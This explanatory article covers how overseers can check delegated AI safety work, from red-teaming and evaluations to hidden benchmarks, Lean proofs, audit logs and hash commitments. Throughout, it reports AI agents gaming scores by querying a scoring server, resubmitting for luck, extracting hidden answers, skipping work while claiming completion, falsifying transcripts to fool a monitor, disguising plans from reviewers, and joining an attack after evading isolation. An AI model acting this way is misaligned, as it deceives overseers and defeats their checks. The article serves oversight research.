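# Verifying delegated safety work without redoing it

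## What safety work is delegated, and what a check has to find

Verifying delegated safety work means deciding whether to rely on work that others did to make an AI system safe, when repeating all of it would be impractical. Companies that develop large AI models delegate a lot of this work. They hire contractors to label data, invite outside laboratories to attack their models, and increasingly give whole research projects to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

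The *overseer* is the person or organisation that commissions the work and is responsible for the decision to rely on it. The *worker* is whoever does the work, whether a contractor, a crowdworker or an AI agent. A *checker* is a person or AI model that examines the worker's output for the overseer.

Overseers delegate safety work because they lack staff or expertise, and sometimes because they want an outside view. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots.

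### Kinds of delegated work

Developers train and test models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. Workers label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, or choose the better of two. These comparisons are called preference data. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of responses or advised in other ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 responses to users in serious mental distress and compared a new model with earlier ones.

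Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute red-teamed the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to the news site The Decoder, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI also cites external jailbreak testing as one reason for calling its later GPT-6 Astra more robust.

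Developers also have outsiders run evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated unusually often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any figure robust. It also warned readers against treating the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

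The delegated task may be to investigate something that has gone wrong. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI delegated an investigation to METR. For the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

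Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is now partly delegated too. Anthropic had its model Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and tried again. It found improvements for all ten, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. To find out whether Claude had cheated, Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4.8 to read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents, and it found cheating attempts in 39.

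### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a developer, acting as the overseer, holds 10,000 such transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. Contractors and AI models have screened them all for misconduct, such as cheating on a test or using a password without permission, and marked each one "clean" or "misconduct". The developer's staff can read about 300 of the transcripts before the developer has to decide whether to rely on the screening.

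The error that matters here is marking misconduct "clean". If a screener marks an innocent transcript as misconduct, somebody will probably investigate and find the mistake. A transcript marked "clean" gets no further review, so the developer may release a model despite having a record of its misbehaviour. Anthropic's monitoring can miss misconduct in the same way. Rereading the 39 flagged transcripts would show whether the flags were right, but not whether the monitor missed cheating in the others. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models.

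The overseer can also make two kinds of mistake in judging the whole job, accepting bad work or rejecting good work. Rejecting a sound screening means paying for a second one and waiting for it. Accepting a bad one may do far more harm. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts a failed training run, after which a company can try again, with a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe, after which it may not get another chance.

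That asymmetry is a reason to make checks strict, but strict checks can flag harmless cases or leave too little data. To catch a useful share of rare conversations about psychosis or suicide, OpenAI's system had to flag some harmless ones as well. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. When METR tried discarding every run in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

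### Honest error, saved effort, deception

What a check has to find depends on why the work might be wrong. In the simplest case, the worker tried to do the job and made a mistake. ExploitGym, the set of hacking tests that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were working on, unintentionally included some impossible tasks, because it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw allows an attack. AI agents may also make less familiar mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which alerts the model that it is being tested. Rechecking a random sample of the work will catch honest errors if they are common enough and the checker does not share the worker's misunderstanding.

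Skipped work is harder to detect because the fault is often an omission. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes long experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which have since been superseded. On large tasks that were hard to check, the agents often stopped early, skipped the trickier parts and reported that they had finished. When asked directly whether they had completed the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. The post attributes this to habits from training that rewarded apparent success, and describes intentional sabotage as unlikely. It gives a 70% chance that this exact behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, but predicts that something like it will persist where human experts disagree about what good work is.

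If a worker skipped part of the task, every sentence of what they handed in may still be correct. To find the omission, a checker has to compare the work with the original instructions and look for evidence that each step took place. The overseer can also mix in items whose answers it already knows, which will expose a screener who read only the first page of each transcript and marked it "clean". Checkers need specific instructions too. In Redwood Research's experience, AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them what kind to look for.

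A deceptive worker knows that the work is bad and arranges for it to pass. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They worked out how to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small in scale. A checker who reads only the falsified document may miss the falsification, however carefully they read. The overseer therefore needs records that the worker could not alter, and has to choose which items to check in a way the worker could not predict. In the transcript case, the agents may have falsified the transcripts, and an AI screener may also have passed misconduct on purpose.

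Carlsmith argues that research needs to meet a higher standard of evaluation when sabotage is possible. A saboteur can plan to go unnoticed for a long time, and can behave well even in tests where admitting to cheating would earn a reward. He adds that physicists and biologists have a good record of judging research, but they have generally not had to do so while many people were trying to sabotage the results.

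### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A check also needs criteria for judging the work. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answer.

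Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". Bowkis and colleagues fear that automated alignment research will hide errors in these harder tasks.

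Pairs of OpenAI's clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. With agreement that low, a checker's disagreement with a worker's label is not enough alone to show that the label is wrong. Some transcripts will raise the same difficulty. For example, careful readers may disagree about whether an agent's final report was misleading, even when it is fairly clear whether the agent used a password without permission.

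Tasks can also look crisper than they are. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is a number of hours, but it depended on how METR decided to treat cheating. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose a problem that a computer could grade. Their AI agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while nine agents reached 0.97 within five days.

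The agents found shortcuts despite the grading. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct, so they could score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The 0.97 was a real result on a held-out test, but it did not establish how well the method would work elsewhere.

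### Judging the output or the process

When work is hard to check directly, the overseer can look at how it was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. You could evaluate a string theory textbook's output by reading it and trying to follow the physics, or evaluate its process by asking who wrote it and how it fared in peer review.

Most real judgements rely on both inspection of the output and evidence about the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be capable of inventing it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code reviewer may be good enough to catch innocent bugs but miss those that an employee has hidden. The review is still adequate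 if there is separate reason to think that the employee is not hiding any. An overseer who cannot use evidence about the process to rule out deception therefore has to inspect the output as though deception were present.

Such evidence is easier to get about people than about AI models. A colleague has a reputation and, usually, a visible wish to do good research. For models, Carlsmith proposes studying their behaviour on tasks whose output is easier to judge, and developing ways to see what a model is trying to do. A scheming model could distort the behavioural evidence, and perhaps the rest as well. METR ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved less, METR could become more worried, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR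 says outsiders cannot settle that question with an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Three types of alignment work

An overseer can test some alignment research but can only argue about other parts of it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments towards a given aim, such as finding which training methods raise a benchmark score. An overseer who doubts the result can rerun the experiment.

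Conceptual research is about what the aim should be and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt writes that it is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress. Carlsmith has the same worry. Experiments and formal proof help scientists and mathematicians settle disputes, but in philosophy and in forecasts of the far future people mostly have to think and argue, and they go on disagreeing.

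Direct alignment work is engineering on a particular system, such as auditing its training data or supervising it during training. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. An overseer can test a repaired model directly, so this kind of work looks about as easy to check as an experiment. But Anthropic acknowledges that such tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. It also acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

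Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research, although in practice it is closely tied to experiments and is often the hardest part of them. An overseer who receives a finished project may therefore need to repeat the experiment and, separately, have experts argue over whether it measured the right thing. People disagree about whether judging such an argument is easier than producing it. In the transcript case, the conceptual part is the definition of misconduct. If the definition omits something serious, staff who apply it faithfully to their 300 transcripts will agree with the screeners and miss the same things.

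## Setting a task so that its result is cheap to check

Some results take far less work to check than to produce. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers took six hours to develop their jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but replaying the finished attack presumably takes minutes. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Checking is easier in both cases because the checker only has to test the one answer that the worker found by searching through many possibilities.

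An overseer can save a lot of effort by asking for results that can be replayed, but this does not help with claims that something is absent. If a red team reports that it found no jailbreak, there is nothing to replay, and the overseer has to ask how hard the team looked.

The same difficulty arises with the 10,000 transcripts. A reader can quickly confirm a "misconduct" label by checking the lines the screener cites, but a "clean" label has no such lines to check, and wrongly marking a transcript "clean" is the most harmful error. The overseer can make part of the checking quicker by splitting "clean" into narrower claims. For example, a program can search every command log for uses of a password, provided the logs are genuine. That kind of search can't show whether an agent's final report was misleading, so somebody still has to read for that.

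### Freivalds' test

In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check matrix multiplication with very little computation. Suppose a worker multiplies two matrices (square tables of numbers), A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and returns C as the product. Recomputing the product by the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications (10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000).

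To check whether C is the product of A and B without recomputing it, the overseer draws a random vector r, a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. The overseer multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is the true product, A(Br) and Cr always agree. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes 100 million multiplications, and the test does this three times, so each random vector requires 300 million. Twenty vectors require 6 billion, less than 1% of the number needed to recompute the product.

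A small example shows how the test can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the worker returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the overseer sees the error. If r is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), because the zero removes the column that contains the mistake. Of the four possible vectors, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

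A single random vector r misses an error at most half the time, however large the matrices. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one non-zero entry, say in row j and column k. Row j of Dr is a sum in which this entry is multiplied by the k-th number in r. With the rest of r fixed, changing the k-th number from 0 to 1 changes the sum by exactly the non-zero entry, so the sum can be zero for at most one of these two values. Both values are equally likely, so the chance of missing the error is at most one half. With 20 independent vectors, the chance of missing it every time is at most one in 2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

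This bound covers deliberate errors as well as honest ones, which is unusual among the checks available to an overseer. It holds only if the worker commits to C before the overseer draws the vectors, because a worker who knew r in advance could construct a wrong C that gave the right Cr. For this reason, *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which uses the test in a cryptographic system, fixes the result first. It also ties the check to the exact matrices that later steps use, since otherwise the system could verify one product and use another.

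How much computation the test saves also depends on the task. *Maverick* (2026), a work on delegating language models' calculations, points out that the test saves nothing when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, because the check takes about as many operations as the multiplication. For small matrices, reading the data can make the test slower than recomputing. The test was switched off in every configuration of the cryptographic system that its designers evaluated.

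### Program checking

Freivalds' test is an example of program checking, the subject of Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A programmer who doubts a program can try to prove it correct for every input, which may take enormous work, or test it on some inputs, which leaves the others uncertain. Program checking is a third option, in which a separate checker examines each answer the program gives on the input actually in use. This establishes only that the particular answer is right, not that the program is right in general.

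Sorting is a simple case. A checker can verify an alphabetical list of names without knowing how the program sorted them. It runs through the list once to confirm that each name comes after the one before, then confirms that the list contains the same names as the original. The second step is easy to forget, but without it the checker would accept an empty list.

When a result is easy to check, an overseer can trust an answer that passes the check even if the worker is unreliable or impossible to understand. The hard part is then writing down everything a correct answer must satisfy.

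### What a machine-checked proof settles

Checking by program has gone furthest in mathematical proof. Lean, a proof assistant, takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The proof can come from an AI model and be far too long for anyone to read. If Lean accepts it, and it adds no extra axioms and doesn't use the keyword "sorry" (which stands in for a missing step), the formal theorem is proved.

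The volume of AI-written mathematics is making such checks necessary. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 719 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026. About 42% of the main results came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned in the repository that some of the others could have problems.

Lean cannot confirm that the formal theorem says what its author meant, or that the proof it accepts matches the author's original argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated the second problem with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a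 valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance therefore showed that the statement was true, but not whether the submitted proof was valid.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because its proof sums a different series. The Lean version also proves a different bound on a pressure term, using a different method. The main theorem still stands, and Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written lemma is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to reuse that lemma cannot cite the Lean proof as evidence for it.

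The mismatches arise because an agent translating a proof keeps revising until Lean accepts the result. If the written argument contains a mistake, the easiest way to pass Lean's check is to replace the argument.

Errors in the theorem's statement are more serious for an overseer, since they change what Lean has proved. For instance, Lean treats the lower bound of an empty set of numbers as 0, so an object that does not exist can look well defined. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This worst-case result does not stop a mathematician from confirming that a particular theorem is stated correctly. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading only those still saves most of the work.

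### Checking that the computer checked the right thing

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for this remaining step, in mathematics and elsewhere. They distinguish the claim an author makes from the "artefact" the computer runs, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. A reliable tool can give a correct verdict about the artefact that doesn't apply to the claim. For example, a script might exclude different patients from the ones the paper describes excluding.

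The procedure begins with a person listing the claims and what would count as success. They then fix the list so that nobody can swap in an easier claim. Several tools check each claim, and the AI writes each tool's input from the original wording, without copying from another tool's code. It also translates each input literally back into a sentence so that it can be compared with the claim. An audit then changes one assumption or number at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes after a change that should matter, it never tested that part of the claim.

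A person makes decisions at four points: stating the claims, reviewing how the AI interpreted them, ruling on any mismatches, and accepting or rejecting the verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that the largest value of *x* times *e* to the power −*x*, for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if its author meant exactly 0.37 and true if they meant a rounded figure. Only the author could say which they meant. The system tested both readings, and two of its three tools refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one, while the third was inconclusive on both.

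Agreement among the three tools would not have helped answer that question, because a single AI model wrote the inputs for all three in the trial and could have put the same misreading into each.

There is little evidence yet of how well the procedure works. Eigner and colleagues tried the tools on two short claims and did not run the audit on either. They have not measured how often the procedure finds mismatches, how much human time it saves or adds, or what a careful reader would find without it. They suggest testing it next on claims whose correct verdicts are already known.

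### April 2026: a score the agents could query

Most safety research is experimental, so a proof assistant cannot check it. The closest substitute is a score that a computer calculates on test data the worker never sees. If the worker can see the tests, passing them may mean little. Eigner and colleagues mention a coding benchmark for which researchers wrote more thorough tests and found that a substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

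Anthropic built its two 2026 studies of automated researchers around scores of this kind. In the first, from April, Wen and colleagues had agents train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model stood in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. It had about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the strong model had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The score was the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance with correct labels that a method recovered. If the weak model got 60% right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brought the strong model to 75% would score 0.75.

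The agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97, against the researchers' 0.23. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They had more time and more freedom than the two researchers. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' computers, but an agent could submit predictions to a server for scoring as many times as it liked. It could therefore recover a hidden answer by changing its prediction for one question, resubmitting, and seeing which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. They also trained the same method repeatedly with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it. In the coding task, which was to judge whether programs were correct, they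 simply ran the programs.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the task. Even so, every score the server returned revealed a little about the hidden answers, and by the end the agents had in effect been tuning their methods on the test set.

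The results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the score of 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse.

One method brought no clear gain on the production model Claude Sonnet 4, where the improvement was half a percentage point. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. It corrects the weak model's labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too faint on the production data to correct much. The researchers suspect they measured the preferences too crudely. They tried only one method, so the trial is weak evidence against the others.

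### August 2026: stricter checks

The August study closed several of these loopholes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in small open models:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- complying with jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes
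- power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- social bias and privacy violations

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a model, which the study then scored on three to five public benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. If a method failed to improve the model's score on even one benchmark, its overall score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by concentrating on the easiest ones.

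One more benchmark for each problem stayed completely hidden. The agents' instructions did not include its name, and its data was stored under a separate user account that the agents could not read. The agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers. A separate evaluator ran the model and returned only overall scores, which made it much harder to work out individual answers, as the April agents had done.

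The study also checked how each method worked. Before training, an agent wrote a short paper explaining the method, its data and its settings. The system froze the paper before any results existed, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the experiment. If the agent edited the code after approval, the monitors had to approve it again.

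None of this removes the bias from picking the highest score. The agents' reported score on each problem was the best of roughly 150, and every score contains some random error. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

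The usual remedy is to test the winning method on something that played no part in choosing it. For each of the ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods for later tests, so it was no longer an independent test of the ones they chose. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the replies. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

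Sonnet 5's repair of an early Opus 4.8 had no equivalent safeguard. Sonnet 5 was optimising the model's score on a Petri audit, and the reported gain was measured on that same audit, so the comparison with the released model probably makes the repair look better than it was.

The agents also beat the human researchers on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method but could not revise it after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result more as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine than as a contest.

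The agents still tried to exploit random error. The study found 39 attempts at cheating. In 26 of them, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, they imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts combined these tactics. Only the resubmissions ever worked, and just one reached the top three for its problem.

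### When the measure is not the goal

Hidden tests and separate evaluators make a score harder to fake, but they do not establish that the score measures what the overseer wants. For example, Anthropic says the fixes in the August study worked without degrading capabilities, and the study's check for lost abilities did reject any method that caused a statistically clear fall on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points before the check would detect it. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop on all ten probably is not. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

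Before using each benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to confirm that the reference answers were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. This check is sensible and takes little human time, but an average benchmark had around 200 questions. The check also doesn't establish whether the benchmark covers the behaviour that will matter once people use the model.

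A benchmark can cover much less than its name suggests. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, but the tests measured only whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. A model that lies because it is told to may do so through a different mechanism, and a fix for one may not work for the other. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism in new settings. Success on them shows that the fix was not tied to particular questions, but leaves other kinds of deception untested. If a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark for it, there is no score for the agents to improve or the overseer to check.

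## The records a worker must hand over

Many delegated tasks have no score, and a bad method can still produce a good score, so the overseer has to examine how the worker reached the result. An *audit trail* is the set of records that lets someone else trace those steps. The overseer should specify which records to keep before the work starts, because a worker who did not save a failed run or a random seed usually cannot recover it later.

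### What an audit trail contains

| Record | What the worker keeps | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every prompt and guideline, including revisions | The worker did a different or easier task |
| Data versions | The exact files, with a list of anything added or removed | The worker tested on a convenient subset, or trained on the test questions |
| Code | The code that actually ran, with the version of every model and tool | The method differs from its description |
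| Random seeds | The starting value of every random process, and other run settings | The result depended on a lucky start, or nobody can reproduce it |
| Full logs | Every input, output, tool call and error, with its time | The worker skipped steps or invented results |
| Discarded runs | Every attempt, including failures, and the rule for choosing among them | The worker reported the best of many results |
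| Decisions | The person, model or program behind each choice and approval | A worker approved its own output, or people did work credited to an AI |

Workers often hand over too little of the log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, sets a useful minimum. The record must contain the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run. A screenshot or a selected transcript does not meet this minimum.

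The log should also cover the software around the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing each agent component's inputs and outputs separately, since the fault may lie outside the model. Suppose the program that feeds transcripts to an AI screener cuts each one off after a fixed length. The screener's "clean" labels will look normal, and the overseer can find the fault only by looking at the text the model received.

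Ezell and colleagues include a model's written reasoning among the records to keep, but warn that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the output. They also suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, or longer when an investigation needs them or the agent works in a high-risk setting. They wrote this for accident investigators. For safety work, it seems sensible to keep the logs at least as long as anyone relies on the result.

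Public research systems fall well short of this list. Ding and colleagues examined 24 of them and found released code for 20, but seeds or execution traces for only nine. The developers of 16 disclosed how they selected the results they reported. The figures for code and traces are fairly reliable, because a second coder agreed with 90% of a sample of the judgements about released material. The figure for selection is less reliable, with only 60% agreement. The survey covers only what developers publish, and a paying client can demand more.

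### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help an auditor. They studied two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four flaws:

- choosing benchmarks on which it is easy to do well
- data leakage, which means letting test data influence training
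- metric misuse, such as reporting only the most flattering measure
- post-hoc selection, which means trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the winner

Luo and colleagues invented a task to make sure that the systems could not have seen it in their training data. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. They controlled the rules and the data, so they could build a separate test for each flaw.

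The test for leakage reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had access to the test labels. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 used the test data in training. But The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three of its 20 runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data of its own. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and its papers didn't disclose them. The papers by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes failed to disclose its substitutions.

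Each system chose benchmarks poorly, but in a different way. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across difficulty groups until Luo and colleagues showed it the best existing score on each dataset, after which the easiest group rose from 18% to 47% of its choices. The researchers found no sign that either system picked metrics to make its results look better, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which metric the instructions mentioned first.

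Both systems selected results after seeing the test scores. The researchers took five candidate experiments from each project and swapped their test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Someone who reads only the finished paper sees the selected experiment and cannot tell how many others there were.

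Luo and colleagues then asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed projects that the model flagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Catch rate | 47.0% | 78.3% |
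| False alarm rate | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows directly how a system divided its data.

Even with access to everything, the auditor missed 22% of the flawed projects, including a third of those with post-hoc selection. Its false alarms would also be a serious problem in ordinary use, where flaws are presumably rarer than in the test set, in which half the projects were flawed. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a flaw, the auditor would, at these rates, flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

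The auditor worked from written rules that described each flaw, so the experiment does not measure how well it would find a flaw that nobody had described. The logs were also accurate. Luo and colleagues inserted some of the flaws by hand, and when they added leakage to a project's code, they edited its logs to match. Gemini 2.5 Flash is now an old model, and a current one might catch much more, but even a better auditor could not find a discarded run in logs that omit it.

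### Fixing a record in time

If a worker can edit the logs after learning what the overseer will check, they can remove the evidence. A *hash commitment* prevents this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

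The worker and overseer use it as follows:

1. The worker finishes the record and computes its hash.
2. The worker sends the hash to the overseer, who notes the date. The record itself can stay private.
3. When the overseer later asks for the record, the worker hands it over.
4. The overseer computes the hash again. If it matches, this is the record that existed on that date. If not, someone has changed it.

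Screeners could commit to their 10,000 labels in this way before the overseer chose which transcripts to reread, much as Anthropic froze its agents' method papers before any results existed. If they committed to each label separately, anyone could hash the words "clean" and "misconduct" and see which one matched, so they would add a long random string to each label before hashing it and reveal the string later.

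With a single hash of the whole archive, the overseer would need all 10,000 transcripts to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this. For an archive of eight transcripts, the worker hashes each transcript, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating this leaves two hashes and then one, the *root*. The worker publishes only the root.

Suppose the overseer wants to check transcript 6. The worker sends the transcript and three hashes: the hash of transcript 5, the combined hash of 7 and 8, and the combined hash of 1 to 4. The overseer hashes transcript 6 and joins the result with the hash of 5, then with that of 7 and 8, and finally with that of 1 to 4, hashing again each time. If the final hash equals the published root, transcript 6 is the one the worker committed to. With 10,000 transcripts, the overseer needs at most 14 extra hashes, or 448 bytes, because each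 level of the tree has about half as many hashes as the level below it.

### False entries and missing ones

Neither method shows that a record was true when the worker wrote it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified entries in their own transcripts, and a hash taken afterwards would only have helped show that the false version hadn't changed since. If the worker is an AI agent, the computer that runs its commands can keep a separate log that the agent cannot write to.

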